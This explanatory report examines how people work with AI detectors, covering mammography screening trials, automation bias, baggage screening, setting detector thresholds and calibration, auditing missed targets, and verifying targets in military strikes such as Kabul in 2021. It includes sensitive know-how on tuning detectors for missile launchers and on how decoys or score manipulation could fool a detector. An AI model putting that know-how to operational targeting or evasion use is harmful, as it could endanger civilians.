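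The trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it cannot show how much the scores, the marks or the second reader each contributed. It took place at a single reading centre with one make of X-ray machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The 44% saving is in the number of readings, and Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour.

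Better software probably explains much of the difference from CAD. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared a newer program with human readers on 115,973 cases. The program alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first reader, but it would have called back 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. The Swedish researchers also showed marks only on examinations with high scores, so about three-quarters of the mammograms had no marks.

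Few studies of people working with medical AI follow patients for this long. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. About 86% reported favourable results, but most measured only short-term performance on a task. The early test of CAD would also have counted as favourable. Several Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

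### Wrong advice

The Swedish radiologists worked with a good program. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the advice is bad. They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories, from normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the experiment were wrong.

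In *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), all three groups of radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and even the very experienced only 45.5%.

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the mammograms. The published rates imply that the very experienced radiologists were also right on about 70% overall, while the least experienced, who followed the incorrect suggestions and overruled some of the correct ones, were right on only about 62%.

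The experiment overstates the danger for a well-run clinic, because few hospitals would keep a program that was wrong on 30% of cases. The radiologists were also choosing among neighbouring categories, where a suggestion can easily change the choice. An analyst deciding between two variants of the same tank is in a similar position, but one deciding whether a box contains a tank or a haystack has more visual evidence to judge by.

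*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports another experiment, in which experts could resist wrong marks. Nine readers, three at each level of experience, examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The study is small, but a mark on a particular vessel may be easier to check than a suggested category, since the reader can see whether the vessel bulges.

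According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch recommended showing users how probable each suggestion is, teaching them how the system reaches its answers and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The face-matching experiments with similarity ratings give little reason to expect that showing probabilities alone would help much.

The Swedish trial, by contrast, showed no rise in false alarms, even though radiologists saw the scores before they examined the images. Lång and colleagues warn that this could change if good results persuade radiologists to rely on the software too much. The trial may have been too short to show such a change. It may also have been too short to show any loss of unaided skill, which Sánchez reports among endoscopists who had used AI routinely.

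### Guns, knives and a less accurate helper

Airport screeners have only seconds to examine each X-ray. Designers of their software usually accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a weapon. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) built software of this kind and tested whether it helped 45 beginners find guns and knives in X-rays of luggage.

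Participants had five or ten seconds for each bag. They saw the whole image briefly, then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they had searched. For half of the 240 bags, an aid indicated "threat" or "no threat" without showing where a threat was. It was right about 85% of the time, which Rieger and colleagues describe as similar to airport systems.

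People judged 88.3% of bags correctly without the aid and 86.3% with it. They found about 90% of the weapons either way, but with the aid they raised false alarms on about 17% of the harmless bags, up from 13%. Their ability to tell bags with weapons from harmless ones (d') did not change reliably, so the aid mostly made them readier to report a threat. With the aid, they also searched less of the harmless bags before clearing them.

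The aid had flagged 97% of the weapons, so people using it must have dismissed some correct alarms or run out of time to respond to them. They had good reason not to follow it blindly, since they were more accurate on their own than it was. An earlier estimate was that aids stop being useful below about 70% reliability, but this one was 85% reliable and still did not help. An agency should therefore compare a detector with the analysts who will use it, on the same images, rather than with a fixed standard.

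Time pressure mattered much more than the aid. People given five seconds per bag were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for those given ten, and most of the extra errors were missed weapons. People given five seconds were also better at finding weapons in the part of the image where they usually appeared than elsewhere, by 4.8 percentage points. This difference disappeared with ten seconds. A hurried analyst who has learned to look for launchers along a certain road may similarly miss more of those parked elsewhere.

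These results come from beginners, and half of the bags contained a weapon, a far higher share than at a real checkpoint. There seems to be no public trial of baggage detectors as large as the Swedish trial. Airports and governments treat detection rates as sensitive because they could help smugglers.

### Threat image projection

Airports measure their screeners' performance at work with threat image projection software, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report the threat get a message that it was artificial, and those who clear the bag learn what they missed. The software records each screener's hits and misses. Screeners also have a reason to stay alert, because the next bag might have an artificial threat.

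It takes many of these tests to judge one person. If a screener finds 80 of 100 artificial threats, their true hit rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, at 95% confidence. If a manager compared two screeners after a week, any difference between them might be due to chance. The measure also covers only the threats in the software's library, and it may overstate the skill of screeners who have learned to recognise those pictures or the slightly unnatural way they sit in a bag.

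If an imagery agency hid fake launchers in satellite images in this way, each would need a shadow that matches the sun's position, and perhaps tracks leading to it. The software would also have to reveal the fake before the analyst sent the report, because if the launcher entered a shared database, someone could send an aircraft to look for it.

The agency would then have to decide whether to draw a detector's box around the fake. A fake with a box tests whether the analyst accepts a correct detection, while a fake without one tests whether the analyst still searches the rest of the image. Both are worth measuring, but averaging them into one score would hide when an analyst checks boxes well but has stopped looking elsewhere.

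### How far do the results apply to military imagery?

Radiologists, students screening baggage and sonar operators all dismissed some correct alarms, and people in several of these experiments followed wrong ones. Because these habits recur across different groups, imagery analysts probably share them. The size of a benefit or a loss may not carry over, because it depends on conditions that differ a good deal between a clinic and an imagery cell.

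Imagery analysis differs most from breast screening in how rarely its outcomes are confirmed. Even with cancer registries, 17 years passed between the approval of CAD and Lehman and colleagues' study. An agency that seldom learns which launchers it missed could use a worthless detector for even longer without noticing. It could get some confirmed outcomes from military exercises, where its own side knows the position of every vehicle, though friendly vehicles in familiar terrain may be easier to find than an enemy's.

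Cancers also look much the same from year to year. The Swedish program learned from more than 10,000 confirmed examples, and each woman's X-rays were taken using a standard procedure. Detectors of airliners and common fighters may have comparable training data, so the Swedish result is most encouraging for routine counts at well-known airfields. A detector for a new missile launcher may have only a few pictures to learn from, taken from odd angles.

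The rarer the targets, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. In the Swedish trial, about 30% of the women called back had cancer. If an imagery cell had the same hit rate (80.5%) and false alarm rate (1.5%), but only one place in 10,000 contained a target, then among a million places it would find about 80 of the 100 targets and raise about 15,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 190 would be real. By contrast, nearly every image of a busy airfield contains target aircraft, and the hard part is noticing what has changed.

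In the Swedish procedure, at least one radiologist also read every examination, including the 30,464 with the lowest scores, and radiologists could take a doubtful case to a meeting with a colleague. The trial therefore supports using a detector to decide which images get a second analyst, but not leaving images unopened because the detector found nothing, which is how machine-first search saves the most time. An agency with far more images than analysts may have to do that anyway, but this trial doesn't show that it is safe.

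Time pressure matters most for analysts watching live video, whose work is more like checking a bag in five seconds than like a radiologist's. They are also less likely to have time to examine the imagery first without the software's marks and then with them. Reading in that order may have kept the Swedish radiologists from following the software too readily.

Smugglers and armies, unlike tumours, try to fool the particular program being used. Under the Swedish rules, an enemy who could make a launcher score 9 instead of 10 would cut the number of people looking for it from two to one. An enemy could also use decoys. In the safety analysis, the program flagged 490 examinations as extremely risky, and 136 of those women (28%) had cancer. Adding 490 convincing fakes would cut that share to 14% and double the number of urgent cases readers had to check. Hospitals have never had to test for such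 deception, so their error rates are likely to be too optimistic for any target whose owner knows that a detector is in use.

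## Where should the detector's confidence threshold be set?

A detector shows an analyst only the objects that score above its confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold shows the analyst more real targets, such as a launcher half hidden by trees, but also more sheds and lorries that resemble launchers. Raising it removes some of both. Changing the threshold takes seconds and needs no retraining, but a setting that looks better for the detector alone may hardly change what the analyst and the detector find together.

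### A day's search for launchers

Suppose a detector searches 20,000 image tiles (small squares cut from larger pictures) a day, and 20 of them contain a missile launcher. All the figures in the table are invented for illustration, including the shares of real alerts that the analyst confirms.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers marked | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| False alerts | 400 | 20 |
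| Precision | 4% | 41% |
| Review time at 30 seconds an alert | 3.5 hours | 17 minutes |
| Real alerts the analyst confirms (assumed) | 75% | 95% |
| Launchers confirmed | 13.5 | 13.3 |

The precision is only 4% mostly because launchers are so rare. Even at the low threshold, the detector correctly leaves 98% of the empty tiles unmarked. A detector that marked tiles at random would have a precision equal to the prevalence, as *Automatic Detection of Solar Photovoltaic Arrays in High Resolution Aerial Imagery* (2016) explains. Here that would be 0.1%, so the detector's precision is about 43 times what chance would give.

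At the low threshold, the detector marks four more launchers a day, but the analyst confirms only 0.2 more, or one every five days, and has to work more than three extra hours a day. The share of real alerts the analyst confirms is assumed to drop from 95% to 75% because of the cry-wolf effect, in which people dismiss more real alerts when most alerts are false. If that share fell below 74%, the analyst would confirm fewer launchers at the low threshold than at the high one.

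The drop could well be larger than assumed. An analyst with a d' of 2.56 who tried to make as few errors as possible would confirm about 87% of the real alerts in the short queue and 53% in the long one, finding 12.2 and 9.5 launchers respectively. But an analyst who kept confirming 90% in the long queue would find 16.2. A unit can't choose well between the two thresholds until it has measured how its analysts respond to each.

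*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a similar trade-off in computer security, where alerts that nobody reviews lead directly to action. When analysts review every alert instead of about one in eight, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. The detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts in the model wrongly reject a tenth of the real attacks.

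### Published operating points

A real search for missile sites produced numbers close to the invented ones. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China that contained 16 known sites. Their detector first marked possible sites. They then ran separate detectors at each one for the parts of a site, such as launch pads and missiles, and combined the results.

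| Method | Sites found | False alerts | Precision | Review time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site detector alone | 16 | 338 | 4.5% | 3 hours |
| With parts, keeping every site | 16 | 39 | 29% | 28 minutes |
| With parts, best overall balance | 15 | 11 | 58% | 13 minutes |

Looking for a site's parts removed nearly nine-tenths of the false alerts without losing a site, a better result than raising the threshold usually gives. The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and these results come from the ones that worked best on those 16 sites.

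Review time depends heavily on the target. In an earlier search of the same area for missile sites, people reviewed about 2,100 possible sites in 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, the 418 alerts in the launcher example would take about eight minutes, and the low threshold would add little work. But a single launcher may need a much closer look than a missile site, which covers a few hundred metres and has a distinctive layout.

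The most detailed military figures come from the 1990s. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes software that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to find vehicles in radar images. The software grouped neighbouring bright pixels into objects, filtered the objects by features such as size, and compared the rest with stored pictures of known vehicles. The last column of the table applies the paper's false alarm rates to the 140,000 square kilometres that Novak and colleagues expected a Global Hawk drone to cover in a day.

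| Stage | Targets detected | False alarms per km² | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 95% | 30 | 4.2 million |
| After filtering | 90% | About 1 | 140,000 |
| After comparison with known vehicles | 80% | About 0.1 | 14,000 |

Even the last stage would produce about 117 hours of reviewing a day at 30 seconds an alert. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms in 30 square kilometres of test images. The true number of false alarms could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 41,000 a day, and other terrain might produce more.

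These were the developers' settings in a test, and they don't show what threshold analysts used in the field. No comparable figures for Maven appear to be public. Pierson writes that there is "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores" and recommends written guidance on validating and auditing detectors and on how their errors carry through into reports. Such guidance probably couldn't set one threshold for everyone, because the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

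### What each error costs

Let p be the probability that an object is a target. Showing it to an analyst causes a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and hiding it causes a miss with probability p. Showing it is therefore the cheaper choice on average when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

where C is the cost of each error. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

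If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alert whenever the probability that a target is present exceeds 1%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general rule that also counts the downsides of correct decisions, such as the 30 seconds an analyst spends confirming a real launcher. When a miss is very harmful, including them hardly changes the threshold.

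Few commanders could put a price on a missed launcher. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) instead lets the user choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. If that number is λ, the threshold is 1/(1 + λ). In the launcher example, moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 380 false alerts and marks four more launchers, or 95 false alerts for each. After the analyst's decisions, the gain is only 0.2 launchers, or 1,900 false alerts for each. A unit that applies the rule only to the detector's output would choose the low threshold if it was willing to accept more than 95 false alerts per launcher, so it could easily choose the wrong one.

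The rule also needs p to be a true probability, and a detector's score may be far from one if targets were much more common in its training images than they are in its daily work. Cannaday and colleagues, for example, first trained their detectors for missiles and launch pads on roughly equal numbers of pictures with and without the object. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

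new odds = old odds × (real odds of a target ÷ training odds of a target)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If half the training tiles contained a launcher but only one in 1,000 real tiles does, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. An analyst who read the score as a 90% chance would overestimate the probability a hundredfold. The correction assumes that launchers and empty tiles look the same as they did in training.

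### New terrain, weather and decoys

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Calibration often fails in a new setting. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), scores can then become too high or too low, and the error can differ by object type and region. A single correction for the whole detector may therefore not be enough.

Models that interpret satellite images can be badly wrong while their confidence scores stay high. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested a crop-mapping model that its developers had tuned on American images. Its accuracy averaged 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe. When the images came from the wrong part of the local growing season, accuracy collapsed and the model mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each scene with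 high confidence. A launcher detector trained on summer images might likewise give high scores to the wrong objects in snow, although the crop results can't show how large the effect would be.

Kolluru and colleagues also ran the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its answers varied. This measure detected the seasonal mismatch in all eight of their comparisons. An agency could use a similar check to send unfamiliar scenes to an analyst for a full search, regardless of the detector's scores.

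The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which adjusts all the scores by a single number chosen on labelled examples. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tested it on detecting shadows in overhead images of unfamiliar cities. Temperature scaling worked no better than leaving the scores alone, and it made 26 of 63 cases worse. Rejecting the least certain pixels was more effective, but matching the accuracy achieved in familiar cities typically meant discarding a quarter of the shadow pixels.

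Weather creates the same problem, and *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found a tendency towards overconfidence in the cloudy parts of satellite images. Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold that kept misses to 20% on clear daytime driving images, but at night the detector missed 28–36%. Separate thresholds for night brought misses back to 20% but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. The numbers would differ for overhead images, but lowering the threshold would still recover faint targets only by admitting more false ones.

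Decoys are harder to deal with because good ones score as highly as launchers do. They reduce the share of high-scoring detections that are real, and raising the threshold would not help.

A unit could notice some of these changes by regularly comparing scores with analysts' verdicts, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) develops methods for this kind of comparison. This works only if the verdicts are right, which is doubtful with decoys. The verdicts also cover only the objects the detector marked. As *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out, object detectors don't give a probability that an unmarked area is empty, so there is no score to check there.

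### Fitting the queue to the analysts

The cost rule treats each alert separately and assumes an analyst is always free to review it. If a unit can spare one hour a day for the launcher search, it can review 120 alerts, so the practical threshold is the score of the 120th highest-scoring alert. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) sets thresholds from capacity in this way, and also uses the capacity limit when building the model that produces the scores. *SaRNet* (2021), which describes a detector for satellite search and rescue, chooses thresholds by the number of detections per square kilometre, which a team can match to the number of people it has.

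A ranked queue does this without a fixed threshold, because analysts start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time. In the launcher example, the first 34 alerts take 17 minutes to review and include 14 launchers. The remaining 384 alerts include four launchers, so finding each one takes about 48 minutes on average. Better ranking saves time even when the detections are the same. In Cannaday and colleagues' study, the known missile sites ranked 63rd on average in a list of about 350, and adding the scores for the sites' parts raised the average to 16th. The best possible average for 16 sites is 8.5.

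An analyst who stops at the 120th of 418 alerts has chosen a threshold, perhaps without realizing it. The unit should record where the review stopped so that a colleague doesn't later assume somebody checked the other 298 alerts and found nothing.

Software can also raise the threshold automatically when alerts arrive too fast. In a computer-security test, *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) compared an adaptive threshold with a fixed one calculated to give no more than one alert a minute on average. The adaptive threshold produced fewer alerts than the fixed one (0.43 a minute compared with 0.64) and spread them more evenly, but it detected a smaller share of the attack activity and still produced nearly 50 alerts when the attack began. In an imagery cell, an adaptive threshold would tend to rise when an enemy moved many launchers at once, which is when analysts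 would most want to see them all.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain mathematically why busy reviewers check less. They study office tasks drafted by AI, but their reasoning applies to any queue for human attention. If tasks arrive at random and take similar amounts of time, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewers' time already in use. Raising u from 50% to 90% makes the wait nine times as long. Each review then delays many other tasks, so it makes sense to check only the riskier ones. In the cost rule, a false alarm therefore counts for more on a busy day than on a quiet one, and the threshold should rise with the workload. A unit that could not accept a higher threshold for launchers would need to hire more analysts or give its current ones fewer other duties.

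### Thresholds for different targets and missions

Using one threshold for every type of object is convenient but often works poorly. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) calculated the best threshold for each type of object in several detectors and found that it varied widely. A single setting could hide nearly all detections of one type while showing the user a great many false alarms of another. The best thresholds also clustered around 0.3 for one detector and 0.7 for another. A unit that replaces its detector and keeps the old threshold may therefore get very different results, even if the new detector is better.

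The right threshold also depends on the mission. An analyst warning of missile attacks might accept 999 false alarms to avoid missing one launcher, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. An analyst counting lorries at a depot might consider a missed lorry and a false detection equally bad, and use 50%. Both can use the same detector on the same image, provided its scores are calibrated.

Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that letting users adjust the threshold themselves helps only if they have the relevant information and can use it. Analysts who review alerts see every false alarm but almost none of the detector's misses, so raising the threshold would seem to them to reduce false alarms without any drawback. To choose well, they would need an estimate of the misses at each setting.

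### Grouping repeated detections

Video greatly increases the number of alerts unless the software groups detections. A lorry in view for one minute at 30 frames a second can produce 1,800 detections, but an analyst needs only one alert. Still images have a milder version of the problem when software cuts them into overlapping tiles, because the same object appears in several. Grouping reduced the 2,079 above-threshold detections from Cannaday and colleagues' detector to 354 places.

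Grouping can also improve accuracy. Suppose a detector marks a real launcher in 60% of frames and a certain kind of shed in 2%, and the software sends an alert only if the detector marks the same object in at least four of ten frames. If the errors in different frames were independent, about 95% of the launchers would produce an alert, but only three in 100,000 sheds would.

A detector's errors in successive frames are seldom independent. A shed that looks like a launcher in one frame will probably look like one in the next, since the roof, the shadow and the camera angle have hardly changed. Ten frames may provide little more evidence than one. Frames taken from different directions would be more useful. Requiring detections in several frames also delays the alert, and may exclude a launcher that is visible only briefly between trees.

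The cost rule does not account for errors that repeat in this way. If the same 400 sheds cause the 400 false alerts every day, an analyst could dismiss them once and have the software hide them afterwards. That would greatly reduce the work the low threshold creates, but the software might also hide a launcher parked beside one of those sheds. Errors shared by the detector and the analyst make the low threshold less useful. The four launchers that appear only at the low threshold scored poorly, perhaps because they are in deep shadow, and the analyst may not recognise them either.

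### Sampling the unmarked tiles

To set a threshold sensibly, a unit needs to know how many targets the detector misses. The audit of unmarked images described earlier is meant to estimate this. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the method for document searches. Reviewers check samples of the marked and unmarked items, estimate the number of targets in each group, and divide the number in the marked group by the total.

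At the high threshold, the launcher example has 19,966 unmarked tiles, of which six, or about one in 3,300, contain a launcher. An analyst who searched 1,000 of these tiles would have a 74% chance of finding no launchers. In that case, the upper limit on the share of unmarked tiles containing a launcher would again be 0.3%, which here means 60 launchers. The analyst then could not rule out a recall as low as 19%, although the detector's actual recall is 70%.

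| Aim of the audit | Tiles to search | Time at 30 seconds a tile |
|---|---|---|
| A quick check, which will probably find nothing | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| A 95% chance of finding at least one missed launcher | 10,000 | 83 hours |
| About 25 missed launchers, to place recall between roughly 61% and 78% | 83,000 | 690 hours |

The larger samples would have to come from many days of imagery, and the figures assume that the analysts overlook nothing.

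Stratified sampling makes an audit more efficient. The unit sorts the unmarked tiles by score, samples more heavily where a miss seems likely, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method for estimating how much harmful content a website's filters miss, and notes that the estimate stays unbiased even if the scores are poor. In the launcher example, four of the six missed launchers are in the 384 tiles scoring between the two thresholds, and an auditor could search all of these tiles in just over three hours.

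The other two launchers are in the 19,582 tiles with low scores. A random sample of 1,000 of those tiles would miss both launchers about 90% of the time, and a sample with no launchers would not rule out as many as 59 among the low-scoring tiles. Stratifying therefore does little to reveal a new type of launcher that the detector scores close to zero. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used stratification to look for rare flaws in tests of AI systems, but still had trouble reaching its goal of 100 confirmed cases and ended up with wide margins of error.

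Analysts could avoid searching thousands of empty tiles by checking the detector against launchers that an agency had located in other ways, such as through intercepted signals. If 50 of these were in tiles the detector had searched and it had marked 35, its recall would be about 70%, with a 95% range of 55% to 82%. The estimate would be too high if launchers found through their radio signals are also less carefully hidden from satellites.

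## How is a detection checked before anyone acts on it?

At the high threshold in the launcher example, 20 of the day's 34 alerts are still false, so an analyst has to check each alert before anyone relies on it. How thorough the check needs to be depends on how the detection will be used. A shed mistaken for a launcher would slightly distort a monthly count of equipment, but on a target list it could get the people inside killed.

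### Five questions

Before a strike, someone has to establish that the object is really there, what type it is, whose it is, whether the information is current, and whether it is a lawful target. Soldiers call establishing the type and owner "positive identification". Imagery is much more useful for some of these checks than for others.

| Question | What a picture can show | What else may be needed |
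|---|---|---|
| Is it there? | Something of the right size and shape | Evidence that it is not a decoy or a wreck |
| What type is it? | Turret, hull and wheels, if the image is sharp enough | Reference pictures of the variants in the area |
| Whose is it? | Markings, and the vehicles around it | The positions of friendly units, intercepted signals |
| Is it current? | What was there when the camera passed | A newer image or live video |
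| Is it a lawful target? | Some signs of military use, some of the people nearby | Lists of protected buildings, legal advice |

The label "tank" may be enough for analysis but not for a strike, because the difference between a T-72 and a T-90, in Pierson's example, can matter legally and affect whether a conflict escalates.

Knowing a tank's exact model may not show which side it belongs to. *Is That T-72 Friendly?*, by Melfi and David, describes a NATO exercise in Germany in which both sides had T-72s. American forces repeatedly targeted their Czech allies' tanks because, according to Melfi and David, soldiers assumed that any Soviet-pattern vehicle was hostile. In another exercise, an American brigade had more than 40 misidentifications. Units that tried AI tools found that the tools could tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, but not tanks from infantry fighting vehicles or one country's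 vehicles from another's. Melfi and David don't name the tools, which may have been weaker than Maven.

An accurate image can still mislead if it is old. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) reports that some of the Pentagon's targeting data was about ten years out of date. In that time a barracks can become a clinic without looking very different from above, and a detector that correctly labels the building would not reveal the change.

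Analysts supply evidence for the legal decision but do not make that decision. According to Defense One (2026), intelligence staff compile lists of possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, and a lawyer tells the commander the likely consequences of various strikes. Those consequences include harm to nearby civilians, which the box a detector draws around a launcher does not show.

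Small doubts about each question add up. If an analyst is 95% sure of an object's presence, type, owner and current position individually, the chance of being right about all four is only about 81%, assuming the doubts are independent.

### What makes a check useful

A check is useful if real targets pass it much more often than false ones do:

new odds = old odds × (share of real targets that pass ÷ share of false targets that pass)

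At the low threshold in the launcher example, about 4% of the alerts are real. If an analyst passes 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, about 29% of those that pass are real. A second check that is just as good and fully independent would raise this share to about 78%. If the second check is instead by a colleague who looks at the same picture and accepts 60% of the false alerts that fooled the analyst, the share rises only to 38%.

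The best checks add evidence that could contradict the image. Earlier images may show that an object detected as a launcher has stood in the same spot for a year, which suggests a wreck or a decoy. Radar or a thermal camera may show that it is made of wood. An intercepted signal may reveal whose it is, if the signal came from that location. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on thousands of past incidents, describes a pilot who linked information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces there.

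An analyst should also check that two reports are independent. If an informant's tip prompted the picture, and the analyst has already used the tip to interpret a blurred shape, the tip can't also count as confirmation.

One of the easier checks is to look at the image without the machine's box or label. This removes the influence of the machine's answer, but it can't add detail that the image lacks.

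Finally, the analyst has to express any remaining doubt. ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) gives seven ranges of likelihood. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. They should also describe the age of their information, consider other explanations, and name evidence that would change their minds.

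These rules would make a doubtful identification easier to spot, but they don't set how certain a commander must be before striking. A judgment that a vehicle is "very likely" a launcher could be wrong one time in five. The confidence levels are even vaguer. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, ICD 203 did not define them, so agencies have used them inconsistently.

### How much does a second reviewer help?

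Melfi and David recommend that a second person look before anyone fires on the basis of drone video, because units often let a single operator identify the target without confirmation. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), a study of storm and fire damage, gives some idea of how much a reviewer might add, although it involved no detector. It analysed 74,128 damage labels that 187 people, nearly all school students, had given to buildings seen from above. One reviewer then approved, corrected or rejected the labels, and a committee made the final decision.

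| | Drone | Crewed aircraft | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered by each pixel | 3 cm | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| First labels that differed from the committee's | Not recorded | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Labels that still differed after one review | 6.9% | 14.1% | 20.9% |

One review removed about 44% of the disagreement with the committee. When a reviewer changed a label on a satellite image, the committee accepted the new label 77% of the time and restored the original 10% of the time. Judged by the committee's decisions, most of the reviewers' errors were wrong labels they had left unchanged. The committee changed 20% of the satellite labels that reviewers had not.

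An imagery cell may have the same problem if it asks a second analyst to approve the first analyst's label. Asking the second analyst to identify the object before seeing that label should help, because any disagreement would then be obvious.

No one confirmed the committee's decisions on the ground, so a change doesn't prove that the earlier label was wrong. When a building straddled two images, the software kept the most severe label, which gave the committee some extra corrections to make. Different people labelled the three kinds of image, and the images came from different disasters, so sharpness may not explain the whole difference between drones and satellites. Trained analysts would presumably make fewer initial errors than students with seven minutes of instruction.

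### 1,000 decisions an hour

Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Whitworth said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose and dismiss targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says Maven can already do this, but Whitworth presented it as an aim.

If one person made all the decisions in sequence, each would get 3.6 seconds. Several people working in parallel would have longer:

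people needed = decisions per hour × seconds per decision ÷ 3,600

A team of 20 could spend 72 seconds on each decision if nobody did anything else. If two people had to check each target separately, each person would have 36 seconds per target.

Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported in 2024 that one targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. She also reported that analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. These figures are now old, and they don't show how much checking others had done before the officer signed off.

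The time spent on a decision is different from the time a target spends in the process. A team could finish 1,000 targets an hour even if each took half an hour to pass through several checks, because about 500 would be in progress at any moment. But in that half hour, a launcher could drive away or a family could arrive.

Working in parallel doesn't speed up a step that only one person can perform. If analysts dismissed 900 of the 1,000 and one commander had to approve the other 100, the commander would have 36 seconds for each. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it does depends on how many people are checking and what each of them has to decide, and the Army's target specifies neither.

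Some published targeting rates probably describe capacity. Officials put the rate at fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with its computer vision, and 5,000 after the military added large language models, according to an excerpt from Manson's book relayed by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. But American forces struck only about 340 targets a day early in the war with Iran.

### Kabul, August 2021

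More time doesn't guarantee a better check. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recounts an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military thought the driver of a car, Zemari Ahmadi, was an Islamic State terrorist about to attack the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans three days earlier.

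Drones had watched Ahmadi for eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the strike, blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, according to CBS News. The Intercept (2021) reported that he suggested observers had treated acts such as picking up a laptop bag and driving a Toyota Corolla as signs of a threat. Corollas are common in Afghanistan, and if attackers are as likely to drive one as other drivers are, seeing one doesn't change the odds that the driver is an attacker. Eight hours of such observations can make people much more certain without giving them better evidence.

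The people checking also missed a child. The investigation found that the child was visible in video of the compound two minutes before the launch, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Said recommended a cross-check in which people would ask what else they might be looking at, and a review of how strike teams look for civilians. The cross-check would have addressed the misreading of Ahmadi's behaviour more directly than another reviewer with the same assumptions.

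Said's full report is classified, so it is unclear who, if anyone, raised doubts during the eight hours. The published findings concern people's interpretation of video and do not attribute the error to a detector. The case therefore shows that human review can fail without software causing the error, but not whether a detector would have made things better or worse. A detector that correctly labelled the car and the child might have helped prevent the second mistake, but not the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber.

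### Iraq and Syria, February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find threats. The military later acknowledged a civilian death, and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. (Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* mentions an earlier military report that found two civilian deaths more likely than not.)

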